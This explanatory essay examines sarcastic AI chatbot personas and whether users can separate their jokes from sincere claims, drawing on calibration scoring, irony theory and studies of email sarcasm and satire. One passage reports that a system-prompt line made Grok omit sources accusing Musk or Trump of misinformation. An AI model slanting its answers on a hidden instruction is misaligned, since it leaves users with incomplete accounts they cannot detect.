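# Sarcastic and edgy AI assistants and users' ability to judge what is true

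## What sarcastic assistants are, and what it means to judge their claims well

A sarcastic AI assistant is a chatbot that does an assistant's ordinary work, such as explaining photosynthesis or fixing code, in a dry, mocking or provocative manner. This manner is a persona, the consistent character and tone in which an assistant answers. Strictly speaking, sarcasm means saying something one does not literally mean, usually to mock. The personas on the market mix it with exaggeration, teasing and, in the ruder ones, insults and swearing, which is why people also call them "edgy".

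A sarcastic assistant mixes jokes and factual claims in the same paragraph. The factual claims are sincere assertions, meaning statements presented as true. Calling them sincere assumes nothing about what the model believes. The user has to work out which statements are sincere and which are jokes, and may get this wrong. A model set up to joke may also get more of its facts wrong.

### The assistants on offer

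OpenAI brought sarcastic assistants to a mass audience on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5 with four optional ChatGPT presets called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains that the presets let users choose an assistant that was, for example, "a bit sarcastic" without writing their own instructions. It also reports that all four met OpenAI's internal standard on sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The company had reason to check, because it had withdrawn an overly flattering update to an earlier model that same year. But a sycophancy test measures whether a model gives in to its user, so a preset could pass and still make jokes that people mistake for facts.

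The GPT-5.1 update of November 2025 changed ChatGPT's preset personalities. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) listed Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky as additions, but according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*, Friendly and Efficient were new names for the old Listener and Robot presets. Cynic was renamed Cynical but otherwise stayed the same. In December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, so a user can choose an assistant that is both cynical and warm. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, the reviewer told an assistant with that combination that Christmas was a few days away. The reply described shops entering "full panic ballet mode" and, a few lines later, gave seemingly earnest advice to be gentler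 with oneself.

The Cynical preset has outlasted the GPT-5.1 models it came with. OpenAI withdrew those models from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but the preset was still on the company's help page in September. On October 20, the technology columnist Kim Komando listed it among the current choices in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, describing it as "dry and sarcastic but still useful" (Komando, 2026).

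Elon Musk's company xAI has gone further with its chatbot Grok, which has also published false and hateful posts on the social network X. An early setting called fun mode gave jokey answers to ordinary questions, though it is unclear whether it still exists. A cruder setting is called Unhinged. Before it launched, xAI compared it to an "amateur stand-up comic still learning the craft", as B&T reported in *Musk's Grok goes off the rails*. On its FAQ page, the company promised answers "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Meanwhile, Musk was calling Grok a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Both descriptions can be true, since an offensive answer may be accurate, but a user who has heard both has little idea how literally to take any given sentence.

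Unhinged is a voice personality that users choose in the voice settings of the Grok app. Grok's official account posted instructions for this in March 2025, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* later repeated them. Unlike Cynic, which OpenAI launched for text chat, Unhinged can signal that it is joking through tone of voice. The most recent sign that Unhinged is still available comes from Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. It tested Grok with accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17, in an assessment last updated on January 22. Its product page, *Grok and @grok on X*, lists unhinged alongside conspiracy, argumentative, therapist and other modes.

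### OpenAI's claim

OpenAI tells users on its help page, "Changing your personality does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do." It adds that the safety rules also stay the same and that the setting guides only how ChatGPT communicates. When GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the model has the same capabilities under every preset and only the style of its responses differs. Neither statement comes with a measurement. The error rates that OpenAI published at the GPT-5 launch describe the model in general, with no separate figures for Cynic or the other presets. The claim still needs testing, and it is clear enough that a test could show it to be wrong.

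OpenAI's sentence is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers what a model can do, not how often its answers are right when somebody uses it. Komando tells readers that the settings "change the tone, not the accuracy", and many users probably understand OpenAI's sentence that way, but that is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. A model could keep all its capabilities and still, in character, leave out a caveat to fit in a joke.

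OpenAI's help page allows a small comparison of the presets because it prints sample answers to the same question under each one. On whether ants farm fungi, the Default answer gives the Latin names of the ants and the fungus. The Cynical answer omits only this minor detail. It still explains that the ants haul leaves home, mulch them, feed the mulch to a fungus and eat the fungus.

All three presets conclude that one could not really teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, but the reason changes along with the tone. The Default answer credits raccoons with nimble fingers and surprising skill at handling objects. The Efficient answer agrees about the paws but gives shoulder rotation, arm length and muscle power as the obstacles. The Cynical answer gives "fine motor skills" as the obstacle, which is close to the one thing the other two say a raccoon has. This is a single example that OpenAI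 picked for display, and a model's answers vary from run to run even without a persona, so it is weak evidence. Still, a measurement would need to cover this kind of drift, and a reader enjoying the "trash panda" jokes is unlikely to notice it.

### Persona prompts and persona training

Developers have two main ways of giving a model a persona. One is a persona prompt, a set of written instructions that make the model adopt the persona without changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The developer puts the instructions in the system prompt, a text that the model processes before the user's first message. The model generates each piece of its answer based on everything earlier in the conversation, including these instructions, so removing them also removes the persona. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quoted the system prompt of the now-retired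 Nerdy preset, which included the line "undercut pretension through playful use of language". In January 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default manner more conversational through what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update". Users can also write their own persona prompts as custom instructions. These can override or weaken a preset, as can a saved memory containing a request for seriousness.

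A system prompt can also change the content of an assistant's answers, not just their style. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling the model to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and for a short time Grok left such sources out of its answers. Nolan reports that xAI reversed the change after users noticed it. The instruction was placed in the system prompt, as a persona prompt is, and it changed what Grok told people without changing the model's weights.

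Persona training changes the model's weights through further training. The developer can collect many in-character answers and adjust the weights until the model produces similar ones, or can score the model's own attempts and adjust the weights to favor those that score well. Afterwards the persona needs no instructions, so deleting a line from the prompt won't remove it. Because the model uses the same weights for everything else, a habit may also appear where no one wanted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes such a case in connection with Nerdy. OpenAI credited the 2025 presets, including Cynical, to improvements in "steerability", the readiness with which a model follows instructions about its behavior. This suggests that Cynical relies at least partly on a persona prompt, though training may have shaped it as well.

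### Misleading the user and changing the model

Whether a persona misleads its user and whether it changes the model are separate questions. If Cynical gave the same facts as Default, word for word, and only added jokes, OpenAI's claim would be true, but a user who couldn't tell the jokes from the facts could still come away with false beliefs. If instead every joke were clearly labeled but playing the cynic made the model careless, users would know which statements were serious and still end up misinformed.

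The two questions also need different experiments. A researcher can test whether the persona misleads people by keeping the facts the same, varying the tone, and asking readers what they believe afterward. Testing whether the persona changes the model doesn't require readers, because the researcher can put the same questions to the model with and without the persona and grade the answers. OpenAI's claim is only about what the second experiment measures, not whether users will understand what they read.

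A user can be misled into over-belief, which is accepting a joke or exaggeration as fact, or into over-doubt, which is dismissing a sincere and true claim as a joke. The Cynical answer about ants could lead to either. Its closing remark that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks is a joke phrased as a statistic. The claim in the sentence before, that the ants protect their crop with bacteria they grow on their own bodies, sounds like a joke, but the Professional preset gives the same fact in sober prose. Quirky, the playful preset, has ants running "subterranean mushroom ranches while dinosaurs were still wandering around", and it is hard to tell whether the mention of dinosaurs is meant as an actual date.

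Two features of the product make the sorting harder than these samples suggest. First, OpenAI describes Cynical as often teasing but giving direct, practical answers "when it matters", so it is meant to joke less as the subject gets more serious, and the user has to notice the change. Second, the setting applies to all of a user's chats, including old ones, so somebody who picked Cynical for fun in the spring will still have it on when asking about a rash in the autumn. Simo put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 800 million in late 2025. If one in a hundred chose Cynical, that would be more than eight million people.

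### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

Users judge a sarcastic assistant's claims well when they show both calibration and discrimination, two ideas from the study of forecasting. Calibration is the match between how confident a person is in claims and how often those claims are true. Of all the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 70% confidence, about 70% turn out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning has excellent calibration but no discrimination, so the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

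For a joking assistant, let *s* be the chance that a statement is sincere, *t* the chance that a sincere statement is true, and *j* the chance that a joking statement is literally true. The chance that a statement picked at random is true is then

P(true) = s·t + (1 − s)·j

The first term covers sincere statements and the second covers jokes. The size of *j* depends on the kind of humor. Sarcastic praise has a *j* near zero, because the literal words are the reverse of the truth. Teasing can be literally accurate. For example, Cynical tells a nervous speaker that nobody cares about the slides as much as the speaker thinks, which may well be correct. That advice is also partly a joke and partly meant, but the formula has to count it as one or the other, which is a real simplification. If a persona changes the model for the worse, *t* falls. If it misleads the user, *t* may stay the same, but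 the user can't tell whether a given statement is sincere or a joke.

In an invented example, an assistant makes 100 statements. Eighty are sincere, and 90% of those are true. Twenty are jokes, and 5% of those happen to be literally true. That makes 72 + 1 = 73 true statements, so P(true) is 73%.

The Brier score measures how well a person's confidence fits the outcomes. Write the confidence in each statement as a number from 0 to 1, subtract it from 1 if the statement was true or from 0 if it was false, square the gap, and average over all the statements. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A user who can tell the jokes from the rest gives each sincere statement 90% and each joke 5%. The 72 true sincere statements then cost 0.01 apiece and the 8 false ones 0.81 apiece, 7.2 in all. The 19 false jokes cost 0.0025 each and the single true one about 0.90, which adds 0.95. The total is 8.15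 over 100 statements, or a score of 0.08. Other users do worse:

| How the user treats the 100 statements | Confidence given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tells jokes from sincere statements | 90% or 5% | 0.08 |
| Cannot tell, but knows the overall rate | 73% for all | 0.20 |
| Takes everything as sincere | 90% for all | 0.23 |
| Has no idea | 50% for all | 0.25 |
| Takes everything as a joke | 5% for all | 0.66 |

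The user in the second row says 73% for every statement, and 73% of the statements are true, so the user is perfectly calibrated. Yet this user's score of 0.20 is much closer to that of the user who has no idea than to the 0.08 of the user who gets the jokes. The gap between 0.20 and 0.08 is entirely due to lost discrimination. A persona can therefore leave average calibration intact and still destroy discrimination. A survey that asked users only how much of the assistant's output they thought was true would not detect this loss, because the average answer would still be about 73%.

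On these numbers, over-belief and over-doubt add the same penalty per statement. Giving a statement 90% when 5% was right, or 5% when 90% was right, raises its expected penalty by 0.85 squared, or about 0.72. But sincere statements outnumber jokes four to one, so there are far more chances to doubt too much, which is why the person who treats everything as a joke ends up at 0.66. Ten misreadings of either kind in a hundred statements would raise the good user's penalty from 0.08 to 0.15. So would a fall in *t* from 90% to 80% that the user failed to notice. Until somebody measures how big each effect is, neither of the two questions about personas is obviously more important.

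The score counts every statement equally, even though misreading a line about a raccoon matters less than misreading one about a dose of medicine. It can also make a sarcastic assistant look better than a plain one, because obvious jokes are easy to mark as false and lower the average. If a plain assistant made only the sincere statements, 90% of them true, its sensible user would score 0.09, slightly worse than the 0.08 above. Anyone comparing the two kinds of assistant therefore has to score the sincere statements separately.

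## How people tell a joke from a sincere claim, and how often they fail

People recognize sarcasm in roughly three steps. They notice that the words clash with something they know about the world or the speaker's views, infer that the speaker doesn't mean the words literally, and then work out what the speaker does mean. When a friend looks out at a downpour and says "lovely day for a picnic", the listener notices that the words don't fit the weather, rules out an honest mistake because the friend can see the rain, and understands the remark as a complaint. This usually happens so fast that it doesn't feel like reasoning.

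Each step can fail, with different results. Readers who notice no clash take the joke as fact, which is over-belief. Readers who notice the clash but miss the intention conclude that the speaker made a mistake. Others recognize the joke but get its target wrong. Over-doubt starts when a true statement is so surprising that readers mistake it for a joke.

Readers' success at the first step depends on what they know. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, asked people to judge short texts whose writers had said whether they were being sarcastic. The title is sarcastic, since the researchers call the task "extremely challenging". In the paper's examples, readers caught "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart", which clashes with a very common opinion. They missed "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend", which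 is sarcastic only if the weather was bad, and a line praising Joe Biden as a great president, which is sarcastic only if its writer dislikes Biden.

Friends can usually recognize a joke because it conflicts with what they know about the subject or about the speaker's views. People who ask a chatbot whether ants farm fungi usually have neither clue. Most ask because they don't know much about ants, so a false statement about ants won't conflict with anything they already believe, and hardly anyone knows what a chatbot's views on ants would be.

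### What theories of irony imply for a machine

Philosophers and linguists disagree about how the later steps work. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice treated irony as an open breach of a rule of conversation. People normally assume that others won't say what they believe to be false. When a speaker obviously does, and seems to want the listener to notice, the listener looks for another meaning that would make the remark sensible, which in irony is usually the opposite of the literal one. The inference depends on what the listener thinks the speaker knows. In bad weather, a friend at the window who says "Lovely day for a picnic" is being ironic, but a friend who has been in the basement all morning is simply wrong.

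Oprea, Wilson and Magdy (2022), in *Should a Chatbot be Sarcastic?*, give the standard objections to defining sarcasm as saying the opposite of what you mean. Someone who sarcastically calls a film "not the best movie ever" is using understatement, and the words are literally true. "Time is money" is literally false, but nobody takes it as sarcasm.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker echoes someone else's thought and shows scorn for it. The friend at the window is echoing the weather forecast, or whoever suggested the picnic. To get the joke, the listener has to recognize whose thought it is. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that the speaker is pretending. The friend plays a fool who would make such a remark in earnest, and the listener has to see through the act, as the friend expects. Oprea and colleagues argue that these two accounts also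 fail to separate sarcasm from everything else, but the accounts are still useful for working out what a listener needs.

None of these accounts is about chatbots, so applying them to one takes some extrapolation. On Grice's account, to recognize sarcasm the user has to believe that the model wrote something false on purpose. But language models are notorious for stating falsehoods fluently, so the user can always explain a false sentence as a mistake. Sarcasm from a model should therefore pass for error more often than the same words from a person.

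On the echoic account, a machine's sarcasm should work when the user can easily identify the thought it echoes, either from their own question or because it is a commonplace. Cynical's answer about the raccoon meets this condition because it mocks the plan the user has just described. Sarcasm about a claim the user has never heard anyone make should fail.

The pretense account is the most favorable to a sarcastic assistant, because a persona is a pretense and anyone who has picked "Cynical" from a menu knows it. But users can know that a character is speaking and still not know which of its statements are true. They also have no equivalent of asking what a human comedian thinks offstage.

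### The same line from a person and from an AI

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested whether people read a machine's irony as an error. They gave 59 Mandarin speakers, with an average age of 23, short written dialogues in which one person makes a remark and a second speaker replies. In one dialogue, the first speaker has eaten fried chicken all day, and the second replies, "You eat so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that the replies came from a human and 29 that they came from an AI companion, but everyone read the same scripted lines. Afterward, the participants went through the dialogues again and chose a reason for each reply that did not fit.

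Each participant judged 40 ironic replies. Those who thought a human had replied chose "irony" 842 times, or about 70% of the time. Those who thought an AI had replied chose it 634 times, or about 55%. Participants chose "misunderstanding", the option for a speaker who had failed to follow the conversation, for 15% of the ironic replies they thought came from a human and 39% of those they thought came from an AI.

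So the worry that follows from Grice's account was justified, although irony remained the most common reading even of the AI's replies. Once participants had decided that a reply was ironic, whether the AI or a human had written it made no detectable difference to whether they found it mocking or humorous.

When an AI sarcastically calls fried chicken healthy, a person who takes the remark for a misunderstanding wrongly concludes that the AI can't follow a simple conversation, even though they don't believe the claim about the food. Dividing errors into over-belief and over-doubt leaves out this mistake, and a survey that asked only whether people believed the literal statement would count these readers as having understood.

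Rao and colleagues also recorded brain activity. One late electrical response, which other researchers have linked to reinterpreting a sentence, was 0.62 microvolts larger for the human's irony than for a literal reply, but only 0.35 microvolts larger for the AI's. They take this as a sign that people put less effort into working out the AI's intention. The response was also smaller in participants who rated AI as more trustworthy, which the researchers take as a sign that these participants understood more easily. Both interpretations could be right, but a measure that can shrink for such different reasons adds little to what the participants reported.

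Users who had chosen a sarcastic preset like Cynical would probably recognize more of the irony than the participants did, because the researchers introduced their AI as a system built in the lab, not as a sarcastic one. But the irony in the experiment was about as easy to recognize as irony gets. A separate group of readers had rated the ironic replies 6.6 out of 7 for irony, and fried chicken is a familiar subject. Subtler irony from an assistant would be harder to recognize.

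Rao and colleagues report that an older study, by Utsumi, Watanabe and Wakayama, found no such gap. In that study, people rated irony from a computer system that predated large language models about as ironic and intentional as a human's. Rao and colleagues suggest that people once treated simple machines like humans without thinking, and now stop to consider what a more capable machine could intend. They also allow that the language, the design or the kind of irony could explain the difference.

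Surface signals can make up for some of what a reader doesn't know about the speaker. Oprea and colleagues built a program called Chandler that wrote sarcastic replies to 250 short social media texts in which people described something they had done. They based it on Akira Utsumi's theory, in which a sarcastic speaker resents that something they expected didn't happen. A program has no expectations, so the researchers had Chandler reply as if it had expected the opposite of whatever the user reported.

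In the running example, a user has won a marathon. Chandler could reply that the user is not competitive, which is insincere but flat. It could reply that the user is definitely competitive, "yay!", which is emphatic but true. Or it could be both insincere and emphatic by saying that the user is definitely not competitive, "yay!" The researchers had people online rate all three kinds of reply and found that both insincerity and emotional markers were crucial for making sarcasm recognizable. The raters considered sarcasm an inappropriate reply to most of the texts, and they did not usually prefer it even where they found it appropriate.

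This is awkward for a dry persona. OpenAI describes Cynical as "Sarcastic and dry", and dryness consists largely of leaving out the "yay".

### Sarcasm without a voice

People also often miss written sarcasm from other people. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments on conveying tone in text. In the best known, one student in each pair sent the other a series of statements on everyday topics, some serious and some sarcastic, by email or by voice. Senders expected their partners to recognize the tone about 78% of the time in either medium. Partners recognized it about 73% of the time by voice but only 56% by email, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

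Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. Senders hear the intended tone in their heads while typing and can't easily imagine the words without it. Developers who write a sarcastic persona and check its answers have a similar problem, because they already know which lines are jokes.

Accuracy of 56% would cause more harm with a sarcastic assistant than it did in the experiment, because most of what an assistant writes is serious. If the assistant in the earlier example makes 80 sincere statements and 20 jokes, a reader who sorts each kind correctly 56% of the time would catch 11 of the jokes, take the other 9 as sincere, and mistake 35 sincere statements for jokes. Three in four of the 46 statements this reader took for jokes would be sincere. At the 73% accuracy that people reached by voice, the share would still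 be six in ten. A real reader would soon notice that most statements are serious and would suspect fewer of them, but would then miss more of the jokes.

*Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (Riordan and Trichtinger, 2016) reports three later experiments on how people interpret emotion in emails, which varied how well the writer and reader knew each other and how much context the reader had. Writers and readers were both highly confident, and again their accuracy did not fully justify it. For chatbots, the readers' overconfidence matters more than the writers', because a reader who is wrongly sure whether a line is a joke has no reason to look it up.

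People seem to do much better with everyday messages. In *I get u*, Pollmann and Roos (2025) collected real text messages and emails and asked both senders and receivers how positive or negative each message was. The study included 347 receivers of texts and 361 receivers of emails. Senders' and receivers' ratings agreed very well, and the researchers found no sign of systematic misunderstanding. Message length, emoji use and how close the two people were made no detectable difference.

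This conflicts with the email experiment less than it seems to. Pollmann and Roos measured whether a message was positive or negative, not whether it was sarcastic. Sarcasm usually reverses the two, so if people had sent a lot of it and often missed it, senders' and recipients' ratings would have differed. Either sarcasm is rare in ordinary messages or people mostly understand it there, and the ratings can't show which. The senders had also chosen their own words for someone they knew, so they could leave out any joke that person wouldn't get. The students in the email experiment had to be sarcastic when told to. A chatbot with a sarcastic persona is more like the students, because it is instructed to joke with whoever is typing.

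People sometimes misread jokes in daily life. In a study by Kelly and Miller-Ott, described by Pollmann and Roos, participants submitted 295 text-message misunderstandings, and 18% of them were misreadings of humor or sarcasm. Typically the receiver missed the playful tone and took the message more negatively than the sender intended. Because participants submitted only misunderstandings, the 18% doesn't measure how often such jokes fail.

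*The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, a 2023 review of research on humor, irony and sarcasm generation, cites evidence that older people have more trouble recognizing intended sarcasm than younger people, and that the use of sarcasm varies with culture. An assistant's sarcastic preset is the same for all of these users. Thompson and Filik, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science in *You're Joking*, concluded that an emoticon may signal sarcasm more efficiently than extra words.

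### Satire that people took as fact

Satire resembles an assistant's longer answers more than email does, because it mixes real information with invention and reaches many strangers. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) studied how 332 American students understood Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a blustering conservative commentator on television. The students watched a three-minute clip of Colbert, in character, interviewing the left-wing radio host Amy Goodman about the Iraq war, then rated statements about what he had meant.

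Students who watched a clip of Colbert rated the statement that he only pretended to be joking and really meant that liberals were wrong and conservatives right. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. Conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert was sincere, and liberal students were more likely to think that the whole thing was satire. Both groups found the clip equally funny, so a user who laughs at an AI assistant's sarcastic answer may still have misunderstood it.

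Political bias only partly explained how sincere viewers thought Colbert was. The score for thinking him sincere rose by 0.38 points with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-step ideology scale, but women scored 1.6 points higher than men, a difference equal to about four steps on that scale. LaMarre and colleagues had no hypothesis about this gender difference and do not pursue it. The evidence is also limited to communication students at one university, who all watched the same clip.

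LaMarre and colleagues blame Colbert's deadpan style. They contrast it with the style of Jon Stewart, another satirist of the period, who stepped out of character, commented on the jokes and laughed at himself. Stewart's viewers could compare his jokes with what he said sincerely. When Colbert stayed in character, viewers had to infer what he really believed, and many assumed he shared their own opinions. An assistant that drops its persona for serious matters, as OpenAI says Cynical does, is closer to Stewart than to Colbert only if users notice the change.

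The students were judging a man's opinions, however, not whether a factual statement was true, so the study offers only limited evidence about over-belief. It is most relevant to political questions put to a sarcastic assistant, because a user who agrees with a mocking line has a motive to think it sincere. In a further analysis, LaMarre and colleagues found that students who thought Colbert approved of placing reporters with military units tended to approve of it too. The researchers conclude that the students' impressions of Colbert's view influenced their own, but they do not call those impressions the main cause. The influence could also run the other way, with students assuming that Colbert shared their opinion.

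For the survey they describe in Nieman Lab's *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019), R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen picked ten of the most shared false political stories on social media every two weeks for six months, 120 in all. Some came from satirical sites and others from people who meant to deceive. The researchers asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether claims based on these stories were true, and how confident they were in their answers.

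Twenty-three of the falsehoods came from The Babylon Bee, a satirical site with a conservative slant. For eight of these, at least 15% of Republicans said the claim was "definitely true". Democrats also believed some of them, but considerably less often. Nine more came from The Onion, and Democrats believed these more often than Republicans did. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, then an adviser in Donald Trump's White House, had questioned the value of the rule of law. These figures leave out anyone who merely thought a claim likely. They also come from the most widely believed stories, and for the other fifteen from The Babylon Bee, fewer than 15% of Republicans were sure.

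Critics have objected that believing a paraphrased claim is not the same as believing a satirical article. Respondents judged a plain sentence, without the site's name, the absurd details or the jokes. One widely believed claim was that Senator Bernie Sanders had criticized a billionaire for paying off students' debts. A Republican who had never seen the article could easily think this sounded like Sanders, and would then count as having fallen for satire.

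The objection is valid, so the percentages do not measure how often readers of The Babylon Bee mistake it for news. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare people who had read the article with people who had not, and their account of the survey contains no such comparison. The survey does show that many people will accept a satirist's invention as fact when it is presented without its satirical context, but it can't show whether they got the idea from satire.

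Garrett and colleagues showed people inaccurate social media posts with different kinds of warning. One said that fact-checkers had found the post inaccurate, and another said that it came from a satirical site. The researchers call the satire label "uniquely effective". People who saw it were less likely to believe or share the story, and they found the source less credible. The researchers do not say how large these effects were.

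Labeling a satirical article as satire works because the whole article is satire. Most of what a sarcastic assistant writes is not a joke, so a user who believed a "This is a joke" label on every response would doubt the assistant's true statements too.

### Do ants farm fungi?

OpenAI's sample answers about ants are short enough to sort claim by claim. The Cynical answer is a paragraph long, and the Quirky answer is two sentences. Some of their claims are facts, some are obvious jokes, and some are exaggerations that could pass as fact.

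| Preset | Claim | Kind | Is it literally true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynical | Ants farmed fungus millions of years before humans farmed | Fact | Yes |
| Cynical | The farmers are "mostly in the leafcutter group" | Stated as fact | Only if "group" includes the leafcutters' relatives |
| Cynical | Ants feed leaves to a fungus and eat the fungus | Fact | Yes, for leafcutters |
| Cynical | Ants protect the crop with bacteria from their own bodies | Fact that sounds like a joke | Yes, for many species |
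| Cynical | Most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks | Obvious joke | No |
| Quirky | Ants have farmed far longer than humans | Fact | Yes |
| Quirky | Ants were "the original agriculturalists" | Could pass as fact | Doubtful |
| Quirky | Ants ran "subterranean mushroom ranches" | Obvious joke | The fungus gardens are real |
| Quirky | They did so while dinosaurs were alive | Could pass as fact | Probably not |

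Biologists have dated the start of ant farming by comparing the genes of living species to work out when their ancestors split. In *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, Ted Schultz and colleagues (2024) built family trees for 276 ants and 475 fungi and arrived at about 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds. They think the two events are connected, because the impact interrupted photosynthesis around the world and left fungi to flourish on the remains. In 2008, Schultz and Seán Brady had estimated that ant farming began about 50 million years ago.

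These dates have wide margins of error, so ants may have started farming a little before the impact. But if Schultz and colleagues are right, ants took up farming because of the disaster that killed the dinosaurs, and the Quirky answer is nearly backwards. Leafcutters, the ants that most people picture, appeared much later, within roughly the last 20 million years. The claim that ants were the first farmers is also doubtful, because some wood-boring beetles grow fungi too, and by some estimates they began earlier.

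A reader would need to know roughly when ants began to farm to notice that the dinosaur line is false, and few people do. The line also echoes "when dinosaurs roamed the earth", a stock phrase for "a very long time ago". Even a reader who knew the date could not tell whether the line was a playful exaggeration or a mistake. The volcano and ant emoji at the end of the answer add to the prehistoric scene but don't mark it as a joke.

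The houseplant joke needs no such knowledge, because most readers have met people with houseplants, and believing it would do no harm. The weakest factual claim in the Cynical answer is about the leafcutter group, and it is written in a serious tone. Leafcutters are only a minority of the about 250 known species of fungus-farming ants. Someone watching for sarcasm would have no reason to question that claim, and would be more likely to doubt the true one about bacteria, which comes right before the joke. How a joke affects belief in the serious statements next to it is a separate question.

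### Readers who chose the persona and readers who did not

Defenders of sarcastic presets can reply that anyone who chose Cynical expects jokes. Some evidence supports this. In the Colbert study, students who had watched the show more often were less likely to think Colbert was sincere, even after LaMarre and colleagues controlled for ideology and sex. Pollmann and Roos collected everyday messages between people who knew each other, and these people understood one another well.

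But the benefit of familiarity was modest. About 95% of the students in the Colbert study said they watched the show at least sometimes, yet their average answer on whether Colbert was sincere was still close to neutral. Users who know that an assistant jokes also can't tell from that alone which statements are jokes. If they doubt every surprising statement, they will reject true ones too.

Familiarity can raise confidence faster than it raises accuracy. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, argue that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate. Pollmann and Roos cite several experiments, including those on email, in which friends understood each other no better than strangers did, although they expected to do better. This may not carry over to a chatbot, which is not a friend and may be easier to learn because its manner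 is consistent. It is still a reason to be wary when users report that they can always tell when Cynical is joking.

The reply fails altogether for people who never chose the persona. A user may post a screenshot of an answer, read it out at dinner or repeat it as something that "ChatGPT said", and the audience probably won't learn which preset produced it. Like the email senders, the user hears a tone that the audience can't. The audience has to judge a claim without its source, as people did in the satire survey. Critics rightly called the missing source a weakness in that study of The Babylon Bee's readers, but it makes the study a fair model of this situation.

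What people choose to share probably makes things worse. Users are more likely to pass on the line about dinosaurs than the one about mulch, so the sentences that get shared will tend to be those that most need the context of the conversation. This is a concern however many people misread Cynical in the app, because the people at risk may never have opened it.

OpenAI's design limits one route. According to its help page, when a user asks ChatGPT for an email, a résumé or a social media post, the text follows the user's instructions and the context, not necessarily the chosen personality. A cover letter written with the Cynical personality should therefore contain no sarcasm. The exception does not cover ordinary answers that a user copies out of the chat, such as the ant answers.

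## How a joke changes belief in the serious statements around it

In Cynical's answer about ants, a true claim about bacteria comes right before a joke about houseplants. A reader may recognize the joke and still wonder whether the bacteria are real. Experiments on people suggest that a joke can lower belief in the statements next to it. Other experiments suggest that such doubt fades within weeks, which would help readers believe the true statements but could also lead them to believe some of the jokes.

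### How doubt could spread

In *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* (2019), Bitterly and Schweitzer offer an explanation called the Speaker's Inferred Motive model. People speak sometimes to inform and sometimes to amuse, and listeners infer the motive from cues. A joke is a cue that the speaker wants to amuse and so has less reason to stick to the truth. The listener therefore lowers their belief in both the joke and whatever else the speaker says in the same turn.

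On this model, readers judge the speaker's motive and apply that judgment to all the statements nearby, rather than judging each sentence separately. A reader who spots every joke can therefore still end up doubting true statements.

Bitterly and Schweitzer add that listeners will disbelieve sarcasm they recognize but may believe sarcasm they miss. A reader who misses a sarcastic line in an answer would therefore believe something false but have no new reason to doubt the rest, while a reader who catches it would reject that line and then doubt the true ones around it. Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments didn't test this, because the jokes in them were puns and self-mockery.

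### Five studies of people who joke about a weakness

In all five studies, someone admits to a weakness, either plainly or with a joke. The first two measured only what people thought of the speaker. In Study 1, 188 people in a classroom heard testimonials for a university writing center. One speaker, who was secretly working for the researchers, either said plainly "I do not write well" or joked "I don't write good" and promised that the center could help others write "gooder" too. In Study 2, 302 people recruited online read about a job candidate who admitted to a poor memory and, in the joking version, then asked what the question had been. Both jokes raised ratings of the speaker's competence by almost 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations.

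The other three studies tested belief. Participants read a job interview in which a manager asked about the candidate's greatest weakness. In Study 3, an aspiring chef admitted that their food lacked seasoning when they cooked in a rush. Some participants then read that it was hard when there was never enough "time", and others read the same sentence with "THYME". In Study 4, a candidate couldn't make Italian food and felt like an "imposter" in one version and an "imPASTA" in the other. The table gives the average belief in the weakness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the drop in belief, measured in standard deviations.

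| Study | Participants | Weakness | Belief, plain version | Belief, with joke | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 302 | Underseasons food in a rush | 4.20 | 3.22 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 600 | Can't make Italian food | 5.69 | 4.68 | 0.57 |
| 5, architect | 402 in both parts | Struggles with geometry | 4.96 | 4.32 | 0.43 |
| 5, veterinarian | (same 402) | Struggles with geometry | 4.48 | 3.82 | 0.47 |

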